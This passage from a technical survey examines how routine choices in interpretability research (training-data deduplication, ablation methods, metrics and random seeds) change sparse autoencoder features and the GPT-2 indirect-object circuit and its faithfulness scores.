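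For a study that only needs good reconstructions, 25 or 50 million activations may be plenty. A claim about a particular feature needs more activations, or at least a check that the feature still appears after training on a different number of them.

### Repeated text in the model's own training data

*Deduplication* means removing repeated material. In work on sparse autoencoders, it can apply to the language model's training text, the autoencoder's training text, or the features in the finished dictionary.

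Large text collections contain a lot of repeated text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a 61-word sentence that occurs more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), 139 million documents in the Pile have at least one exact copy, partly because the Pile's creators deliberately included some sources more than once.

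The best-measured effect of deduplication on models is reduced memorization. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a sequence from the training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4 and one on a version of C4 without repeated 50-token strings. Among sequences repeated fewer than 35 times in C4, the first model had memorized 3.6% and the second 1.2%. Deduplication did not help with sequences repeated more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that some copies differed slightly and so were not removed.

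In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the Pile and the same eight sizes on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated copy had only about 207 billion, so the "deduped" models went through it about one and a half times. These models therefore also saw repeated text, though it was repeated more evenly.

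*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) found that the deduped models memorized only slightly less than the models trained on the original text, and mentions the second pass over the deduplicated text as a possible reason. Its test used 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, which is shorter than the test used for C4, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

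Deduplication did not clearly improve Pythia's language modeling. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found a benefit in a more extreme case, where 79% of the text was redundant. With the same number of training tokens, a model adapted on the deduplicated text scored 0.029 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) at recognizing disease names than one adapted on the original text. None of these studies looked at sparse autoencoder features, but a model that has memorized a passage may well process it differently from one that hasn't.

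### Repeated text in the autoencoder's training data

Even if the language model stays the same, copies in the autoencoder's training text give some activations more weight. Suppose activation $x_u$ occurs $m_u$ times among $N$ training tokens. The average reconstruction error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_u m_u\, \|x_u - \hat{x}_u\|_2^2 ,$$

so a passage with 6,000 copies counts 6,000 times as much as a passage that occurs once.

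If a training set of 500 million tokens contains 6,000 copies of a sentence like the one in C4, which is about 80 tokens long, the copies make up about 480,000 tokens, or only about 0.1% of the total. Suppose two features each reduce error by one unit on every token where they are active. A feature that is active throughout this sentence and nowhere else would reduce total error about 24 times as much as a feature for a rare but real concept that appears on 20,000 tokens in many different documents.

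| | Error saved by the sentence feature | Error saved by the concept feature |
|---|---|---|
| with all copies | 480,000 | 20,000 |
| with one copy | 80 | 20,000 |

The sentence feature is worth 24 times as much as the concept feature when the training text includes the copies, but only 1/250 as much when they are removed. If the dictionary is nearly full, the copies could determine which of the two features it includes.

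The real effect is probably weaker, because copies of a sentence usually follow different text, so their activations differ, and existing features may already reconstruct the sentence well. If the language model has memorized a repeated sentence, a feature for that sentence may describe something the model does. But the feature could also come entirely from the autoencoder's training text, and you couldn't tell which from the dictionary.

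Duplicate passages can also mislead people who label features. If a feature's ten strongest examples are all copies of the same paragraph, the feature will seem to be about that paragraph, even if it is also active on many others.

### Repeated features in the dictionary

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists imbalanced training data, too little pressure toward sparsity and poor optimization as possible causes of duplicate features, meaning several features that represent the same or nearly the same concept. Duplicates can make a dictionary look more reproducible than it is.

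Researchers often compare two runs by pairing their features one-to-one and averaging the cosine similarities. If each run produces a dictionary of ten features, and five pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and five have 0.35, the average is 0.65. Adding four copies of one well-matched feature to both dictionaries raises the average to 0.74, although neither dictionary contains anything new.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured this effect in October. Their method replaces the autoencoder's encoder with a slower search for the best features for each activation. It also includes a penalty on active features that are too similar to each other. Without this penalty, they got thousands of duplicates, so they recalculated the consistency score after removing them:

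| Model | Features removed | Consistency before | Consistency after | Consistency with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images) | 41% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-160M | 29% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The penalty makes the method less consistent as measured by the raw score, but the version without the penalty has no advantage once the duplicates are removed.

The size of the correction depends on what counts as a duplicate. These figures use a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.6, which could also catch features that are related but different. Stricter cutoffs removed fewer features and moved the score back toward its original value. The experiment used a variant of Choi and colleagues' own method. They also found duplicates in ordinary ReLU autoencoders, but didn't report how much those scores would fall. It would be reasonable to ask for the number of duplicates whenever a paper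 reports consistency, but not to subtract 0.05 or 0.07 from other people's results.

### Testing deduplication with Pythia

Repeated text could plausibly change sparse autoencoder features, but we have not yet found a study that directly compares the features with and without text deduplication.

The two versions of Pythia would make such a test fairly cheap, because the language models already exist. A researcher could train four kinds of autoencoder:

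| | Autoencoder trained on the original Pile | Autoencoder trained on the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | A | B |
| Pythia-deduped | C | D |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of repeated text in the autoencoder's training data, and comparing A with C would show the effect of repeated text in the model's own training data. All four should use the same number of tokens, have about the same L0, and be run with several seeds.

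It is better to compare a Pythia model with its deduped version at step 98,000 than at the end of training, because by the end the deduped version has started a second pass through its training text. At step 98,000, each model has seen roughly 206 billion tokens, and the deduped version is just short of the end of its first pass. Pythia's developers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

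The researcher can safely compare directions between A and B, which come from the same model, but not between A and C, because separately trained models may represent the same thing in different directions. To compare A and C, the researcher would have to run both models on the same new text and match features that are active on the same tokens.

The most informative features would be those active mainly on passages that appear many times in the Pile. If these features appear in A and C but not in B or D, they come from the autoencoder's training text. If they appear in A and B but not in C or D, they probably reflect what the language model has memorized.

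## One circuit in GPT-2 under thousands of analysis settings

A circuit depends on two sets of prompts that researchers choose. One set presents the task, and the other supplies the values that replace everything outside the circuit. Researchers also choose details such as how many replacement prompts to average over. They have studied these choices most thoroughly for one circuit in GPT-2 small.

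### The task and the claimed circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Each name therefore takes up one position and each answer is one token, but the evidence covers only names that GPT-2 doesn't split.

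They scored the model by its *logit difference*, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads produce most of this behavior. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces attention to "John". *Name mover* heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely and backup heads that copy the name only when the usual name movers are missing.

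To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average and left the MLPs unchanged. They took the averages from reference prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which have no single right answer. Averages over ordinary task prompts would have kept the information that a name was repeated, because every task prompt repeats one. The researchers averaged within each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

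With everything outside the circuit replaced, the circuit's margin was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This is the circuit's best-known faithfulness score, but Wang and colleagues had already found that faithfulness wasn't enough. When they removed all the name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the full circuit. A targeted search also found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09.

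The choice of prompts also limits what the circuit explains. Wang and colleagues tried adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompts, so that both names appeared twice before the model predicted the next name. GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. Some heads in the circuit also attended to the second "Mary", which can't happen in the task or reference prompts.

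### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept this circuit fixed and varied the test. They had compared seven earlier studies of how language models work and found that no two used the same ablation method. These are some of the alternatives they tried:

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
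|---|---|---|---|
| what to replace | whole heads | single connections | substantially higher |
| replacement value | average over reference prompts | value from one reference prompt | lower |
| token positions | kept apart | not kept apart | lower |
| reference set | about seven prompts per template | more prompts | higher |
| order of calculation | average the margins, then take a percentage | take a percentage for each prompt, then average | substantially higher |

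Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing a single connection (an *edge*) changes what only one later component receives. If head A is in the circuit because it sends information to head B, a test on whole heads also preserves anything A sends to C, while a test on edges preserves only the connection from A to B. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it on heads. The test closest to their hypothesis, which replaced edges and treated token positions separately, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit usually preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This may be because the circuit left out connections that normally weaken that preference.

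The replacement value matters because one reference prompt brings its own names with it. An average blurs them, and a larger reference set should blur them further. That would explain why scores rose steadily with the size of the set, and why they were lower with values from a single prompt, which is much like a reference set of one. (The drop was statistically clear for heads but not for edges.)

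Token positions matter because a head can have one function at the second "John" and another at the end of the prompt. The original circuit includes each head only at certain positions, so a test that ignores positions doesn't test that circuit.

The order of calculation can change the score substantially. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs add up to 5, so dividing the totals gives the circuit a score of 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the model's margin on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage for that prompt can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

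The circuit also scored as more faithful when the repeated name came first in the prompt, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Scores varied widely between individual prompts, and the circuit and the model behaved differently on many of them even when the average score was good.

Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer built to run a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, but replacing its value with one from another input preserves it. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. Three automatic methods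 for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three matched the replacement circuit perfectly.

For the names task, zero ablation also tests whether the circuit contains the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. Averaging over reference prompts tests only which name the circuit predicts. A researcher could reasonably want either test. The size of the reference set and the order of calculation are harder to justify this way because no hypothesis about GPT-2 depends on them.

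### Thousands of combinations and nine possible claims

Miller and colleagues changed how they tested an existing circuit, while Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for a new circuit under each combination of settings and checked whether the conclusions agreed. The practical motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a provider submits a circuit as evidence, a second competent analyst with the same model and software should be able to reach a compatible conclusion.

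The study kept GPT-2 small and the names task and varied seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| discovery objective (what the search for important edges tries to preserve) | 7, of which 6 ran |
| ablation method | 7 |
| corruption distribution (the kind of reference prompt) | 4, for the five ablation methods that use one |
| metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
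| threshold the circuit has to reach | 3 |
| prompt variant | 2 |
| sample of prompts | 5 |

Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main runs and drafted an abstract for either outcome. Runs using one discovery objective always crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. These came from 1,320 searches, since the metric and threshold only determine which circuit to select from a search's results.

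Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either, was 4%. For example, two circuits with 200 edges each that share 15 edges have an overlap of 3.9% (15/385). The mean overlap was 14%, about 45 times what Mahale would expect from random circuits of the median size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also found many different circuits for this task when several settings varied at once, and *CIRCUS* (2026) found that analysts' choices changed the circuits in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

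Two circuits can differ in their edges and still support the same conclusion, so Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a claim. The claim says whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few components ("sparse"), a moderate number or many ("distributed"). That makes nine possible claims. Here is how often each one appeared:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
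|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The *flip rate* is the chance that two combinations picked at random lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that lead to claim $c$. Suppose ten analysts study the same model, and five reach one claim, three reach another and two reach a third. There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs of analysts, and $5 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 28$ of them agree. The flip rate is $1 - 28/90$, or about 69%.

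The flip rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%. With nine claims, the highest possible rate is about 89%, reached when all nine are equally common. The *modal share*, the share of the most common claim, was 41.1%, far below the 80% minimum Mahale would accept for an official filing. Different boundaries between the size classes gave flip rates between 70% and 77%, so the result doesn't depend on exactly where Mahale drew them.

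The two most common claims place the same behaviour in different layers, one early and one late. In the table, location is closely tied to circuit size. About 84% of the distributed circuits are mainly in early layers, and about 74% of the sparse ones are mainly in late layers. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described has parts in both, because its name movers near the end of the network depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. A small circuit could capture mostly the last step, while a large one also includes much of what comes before. Mahale calls the two claims a contradiction, and they are one for anyone who has to report a single answer, but both could be incomplete descriptions of the same process.

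### Input preparation and the other settings

To measure how much each choice matters, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs that had the same option for that choice. For example, the flip rate among pairs with the same metric measures how often two analysts who agree on a metric in advance still disagree.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.732 | |
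| metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| ablation method | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| discovery objective | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| corruption distribution | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| sample of prompts | 0.731 | 0.001 |

The last three choices concern input preparation. Changing the sample of prompts or the prompt variant made almost no difference. The kind of reference prompt mattered nearly as much as the discovery objective, but all of these effects were much smaller than the metric's.

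Input preparation can still matter for circuits. Mahale also analysed the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) and attributed 78.8% of it to the interaction between ablation method and corruption distribution, and only 0.7% to the metric. This is compatible with the earlier result, although the two seem to conflict.

An interaction means that the effect of one choice depends on the other. Suppose there are only two ablation methods and two kinds of reference prompt, and they produce circuits of these sizes:

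| | Reference prompts 1 | Reference prompts 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation A | small | large |
| Ablation B | large | small |

If all four combinations are equally common and the claim depends only on size, about half of all pairs disagree. Fixing ablation A doesn't reduce the disagreement, because half of the remaining circuits are small and half are large. The same is true of fixing reference prompts 1. The interaction between the two choices explains all the variation in size, so the disagreement disappears only when both are fixed.

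The table of flip rates fixes one choice at a time, so it can't show an effect like this. The effect of reference prompts combined with an ablation method could therefore exceed the 0.022 listed for corruption. A report that gave only the ablation method or only the reference prompts could omit most of what determined the circuit's size.

The two analyses also measure different outcomes, circuit size and the claim drawn from the circuit. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 edges counts as variation in size, but Mahale's circuits with those edge counts all led to the same claim. A change in the dominant layer can alter the claim without changing the size.

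Part of the metric's effect may come from the combinations it eliminates. Many combinations produced no circuit because nothing met the threshold, and this happened much more often with some metrics than with others:

| Metric | No circuit |
|---|---|
| comprehensiveness (what is lost when the circuit is removed) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence (how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's) | 63.0% |
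| logit difference | 67.9% |
| sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone) | 77.9% |

Overall, 52.3% of the combinations dropped out. Comprehensiveness was meant to supply a quarter of the circuits but supplied 52% of those that remained. This imbalance also affects the flip rate of 0.594 with the metric held fixed. Larger groups contain many more pairs, so about 77% of the pairs behind that rate come from comprehensiveness alone. The rate mostly describes how well analysts would agree if they all chose comprehensiveness, and it could be quite different for the other metrics.

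### How much of the disagreement is about size

When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27. That is a larger drop than fixing any of the seven choices produced. For comparison, random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 0.42. The discovery methods therefore found something more stable than chance, but the details by size are less tidy than those averages:

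| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component in the model, so they all lead to the same claim. This makes them seem more consistent than the discovered circuits at some sizes. It also reverses the comparison when all sizes are pooled, giving random circuits the lower flip rate (0.68 against 0.73 for discovered circuits).

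The figure of 0.27 is an average over circuits of very different sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges never disagreed, but about 45% of equal-size pairs with 2,000 edges or fewer did. An analyst who wants a circuit small enough to understand will be working with the smaller ones, so 0.27 is too low an estimate for that purpose.

On the other hand, extreme cases inflate the overall figure of 73%. Sixty percent of the circuits had either 10 edges or 10,000. Ten edges can connect at most 20 components, fewer than the 26 heads in the original circuit, and 10,000 edges are nearly a third of all the connections in Mahale's description of the model. About 18% of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. These pairs are bound to disagree if the smaller circuit counts as sparse and the larger one as distributed.

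Deciding which analyses are "defensible" is a familiar problem. Every option in the grid came from a published implementation, but an experienced researcher might not publish the result of every combination. Someone who got a circuit with 10,000 edges would probably change the settings and try again. Restricting the grid to plausible circuits might lower the flip rate, but the results for circuits of equal size suggest that much disagreement would remain. Even when Mahale left size out of the claim and also held it fixed, 27% of pairs disagreed about the layers.

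The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, with 924 searches and preset criteria for what counts as a replication. As of August 2026, none of the searches had been run, and no result appears to have been published by early December. The test may be informative, because *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes develop name movers and similar heads at about the same point in training, and that the algorithm for this task often stays the same even when the heads involved change.

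### One mechanism or many

That last finding suggests an objection to the whole comparison. If different heads can carry out the same algorithm, different circuits may describe the same mechanism, and a high flip rate would be weak evidence about whether researchers understand it.

Researchers have begun to question whether each task has a unique circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether interpretability's criteria guarantee a single explanation, and found many explanations that fit equally well in small networks trained on logical functions. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) challenges the assumption that each of a language model's abilities has its own well-defined circuit.

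*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that many circuits can share one mechanism. It examines a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a series of unrelated words, later sees the first few again, and has to predict the word that followed them the first time. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency ranges, from uncommon to very common, plus a mixed control set. Taking three samples from each of these five sets for each model gave 75 circuits.

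Edges that appeared in only one frequency range's circuits were useful across all ranges. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all ranges, the accuracy gain on other ranges was 81–97% of the gain on the range the edges came from. The circuits had looked specialized because those for different ranges shared slightly fewer edges than those for the same range, and because in the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges.

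In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictly shared edges and the full circuits. The researchers also copied activations at the last position from a prompt with words of one frequency to a prompt with words of another, and the models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

Even repeating the procedure on a new sample from the same range changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a range, but the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method returns one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

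To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. Weak tests alone are therefore unlikely to explain the failure to find separate mechanisms in the copying task.

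The distinction between heads and edges mattered here too. Keeping every connection from a component in the shared core, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. For the names circuit, Miller and colleagues found that testing whole heads gave lower scores than testing edges. The tasks and measures differ, but readers can't correct for this choice by assuming that one kind of test always gives higher scores.

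Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study don't behave alike. If two circuits implement the same mechanism, they should tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. The circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015.

Two circuits can agree on most prompts and still have a low kappa. If each gets 90% of prompts right and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of prompts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Mahale's result means that knowing which prompts one circuit gets wrong barely helps predict which ones another gets wrong.

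This is evidence against treating all of Mahale's circuits as interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that they use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated the same measure. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, yet kappa was near zero for pairs from the same frequency range and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different ranges. If a kappa near zero meant different mechanisms, circuits for words in the same frequency range would have less in common than circuits for words in different ranges, which is hard to believe. When circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on a few mistakes, which may come from small disturbances caused by the ablation.

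Many of Mahale's circuits also perform poorly. The smallest, which make up a third of the total, were about 51% accurate, so they may have no working mechanism to compare. Poor performance can't fully explain the low kappa, because it stayed below 0.05 at larger sizes too, where accuracy reached 95%. However, the larger circuits may be affected by the problem with rare mistakes.

The discovery methods may also contribute. Mahale's searches estimated each edge's importance from gradients, which is fast but approximate. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used a slower method that removes edges one at a time and measures the effect. When they tried a gradient method at the same circuit sizes, the resulting circuits recovered only 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy, while the slower method's circuits recovered 79–99%. Nobody knows whether the gap would be as large for the names task in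 GPT-2.

The case for a single mechanism also has limits. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose copying because it involves only one rule, and their smaller repetition on subject–verb agreement included only some of the tests. They mainly varied frequency, while Mahale varied the analysis itself. They also cite 2026 research on the names task in which different templates produced systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small and two other models. Circuits that are interchangeable when only the words change may not be when the ablation method or sentence structure changes.

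Applying the transfer test to Mahale's circuits would be more informative than comparing their mistakes again. A researcher could take two circuits of similar size that both perform well but were found with different ablation methods, start from the edges they share, and add the remaining edges from each in turn. If each set of extra edges helped about equally under both methods, the circuits would probably be versions of one mechanism. If each set helped only under the method used to find it, the choice of ablation would have changed what the circuit has to do, as in the toy model that Miller and colleagues studied.

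## What the cases share, and how the effects compare with random-seed variation

In all six cases, a setting that looked routine affected a result, but some of the claims that depended on it were weakened more than others.

| Choice | Could readers see it? | What it changed | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| how the tokenizer splits numbers | seldom; 11 of 120 surveyed papers mention it | the model | narrowed: spikes alone don't show that a model organizes numbers by last digit |
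| single-token words in tests of whether models "work in English" | yes | the words tested | narrowed: the effect is strongest for nouns and verbs |
| context length of the GPT-2 autoencoders | not in the release announcement | the features and the score | narrowed: the published losses hold for the first 128 tokens |
| outlier tokens and activation scaling | partly; one large release omits its cutoff | the score, and the features if applied in training | reversed: the best of nine autoencoders by the usual score was the worst outside PC1 |
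| the autoencoder's training text | often named, seldom varied | the features | weakened: a missing feature is poor evidence of a missing concept |
| settings for finding and testing a GPT-2 circuit | mostly stated, seldom varied | the circuit and the score | weakened: other defensible settings give other circuits and other scores |

No row is marked "unaffected", partly because researchers seldom publish papers about choices that make no difference. But in the same areas, the causal evidence for periodic number features still held, and Liu and Deng's attention rankings were nearly the same with and without normalization.

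Researchers can also get different results without changing any setting. Training starts from random numbers, and a different *random seed* (the number that determines them) can lead to a different dictionary. Researchers should take a preprocessing effect seriously only if it is larger than this variation.

### How much identical runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose kept the language model, the text and its order fixed, and changed only the random seed for the autoencoder's starting weights. To decide which features were shared across seeds, they used the strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues later used, with a cosine cutoff of 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M.

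Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had higher overlap than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

Adding more runs didn't produce a complete list of features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the feature it was paired with in another run (cosine similarity 0.10) was active on fragments of longer words.

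To find out which features recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They took one run as a reference and estimated how often each of its features came back:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the reference run, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run $k$. The average was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. About half came back in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth came back in at most 5%. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

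| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The L1 autoencoder is by far the most repeatable, but it explains the least variance. More training reduced the share of features that almost never reappeared, but that share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

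There is no single figure for seed noise. One study found 30% overlap between seeds and another found an average recurrence of 75%, but the two differ in model, dictionary size, layer and matching rule. To judge whether a preprocessing effect is large, researchers have to measure seed noise in their own setup.

### Different features, similar subspaces

Two dictionaries can share no features and still cover the same ground. Suppose one run learns three features that point along the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes, and another learns

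$$\tfrac13(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,\,2,\,2).$$

In each run, the three features are directions at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between any feature in one run and any in the other is 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.7 would find no match.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The features that rarely reappeared across runs were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions from one run's unstable features also described another run's unstable features well. When they made artificial data with 20 known features confined to two dimensions, autoencoders recovered those features unreliably but recovered 80 ordinary features almost every time.

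This makes shared subspaces a good explanation for some seed variation, though the researchers don't claim they explain all of it. The unstable features in GPT-2 also spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so a match between subspaces is a much looser agreement than a match between features.

Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. In an untrained copy of GPT-2, stable features mostly disappeared, although automatic descriptions of its features could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the model has learned, and a readable label doesn't show that a feature is stable.

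### Circuits from resampled prompts

Circuits vary too, even when the task and method stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others dropped out. They then used each new set to search for a circuit. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap between two circuits was 56%.

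Some of this variation comes from the language model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing an edge varied across prompts, often with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Estimating the effect from gradients, as most fast methods do, often raised the standard deviation above the mean. The search then uses these noisy scores to keep or drop each edge, so a small difference in score can determine whether an edge is kept.

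Circuits were more consistent when the researchers generated fresh prompts (79%) or paraphrased the old ones (80%) than when they redrew the old ones. This is surprising because new prompts should normally add at least as much variation. The paraphrasing average also leaves out one of the three tasks. So 56% is a useful warning but not a baseline that other studies can use.

Changing the method could alter the circuit more than redrawing the prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two variants of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the task of completing a range of years. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 8.6%, and each gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

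In Mahale's study, fixing the sample of prompts hardly reduced disagreement between claims, but everything else still varied. Agreeing on prompts barely helps two analysts who use different metrics and ablation methods. The study therefore doesn't rule out that two analysts with identical methods would find different circuits if they used different prompts.

### Separating a setting from the seed

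Ghosh and colleagues give a theorem that helps to explain the difference between seed noise and a preprocessing effect. Train one autoencoder on a full set of activations and another on a random fraction of them. Let $\bar D_1$ and $\bar D_q$ hold their feature directions, scaled to length one. As the amount of data grows,

$$\min_P \|\bar D_q - \bar D_1 P\|_F \to 0,$$

where $P$ only reorders the features. In words, the two dictionaries become the same. This requires four conditions:

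- both runs have the same objective, including the same preprocessing
- the average loss on the sample approaches the average over all the data
- training finds the best solution
- only one set of features is best.

The random seed can change which features are learned when training stops short of the best solution or when several sets of features are equally good. A different normalization rule or training text changes the objective, so the best features may differ even with unlimited data and perfect training.

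In practice, researchers can tell the two apart by training several runs under each setting. Suppose someone trains three autoencoders with BOS activations in the data (setting A) and three without them (setting B), all with different seeds, and gets these invented results:

| Pairs of runs | Shared features | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 52%, 55%, 58% | 55% |
| B with B | 50%, 53%, 56% | 53% |
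| A with B | nine values between 38% and 46% | 42% |

The effect of the setting is the drop in overlap beyond what seeds produce by themselves:

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\big(\bar J_{AA} + \bar J_{BB}\big) - \bar J_{AB} = 54 - 42 = 12 \text{ points}.$$

Two autoencoders, one of each kind, overlap by about 42%, but 46 of the remaining 58 percentage points appear even when the setting is unchanged. A researcher who trained only one of each kind might attribute all 58 points to BOS tokens.

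The 15 overlaps aren't independent, because each run appears in five of them. A safer check is to shuffle the labels A and B among the runs and recalculate $\Delta$. Six runs can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the true grouping gives the largest gap, there is a one in ten chance of that happening by luck. With four runs per setting, there are 35 groupings, and the chance falls below 3%.

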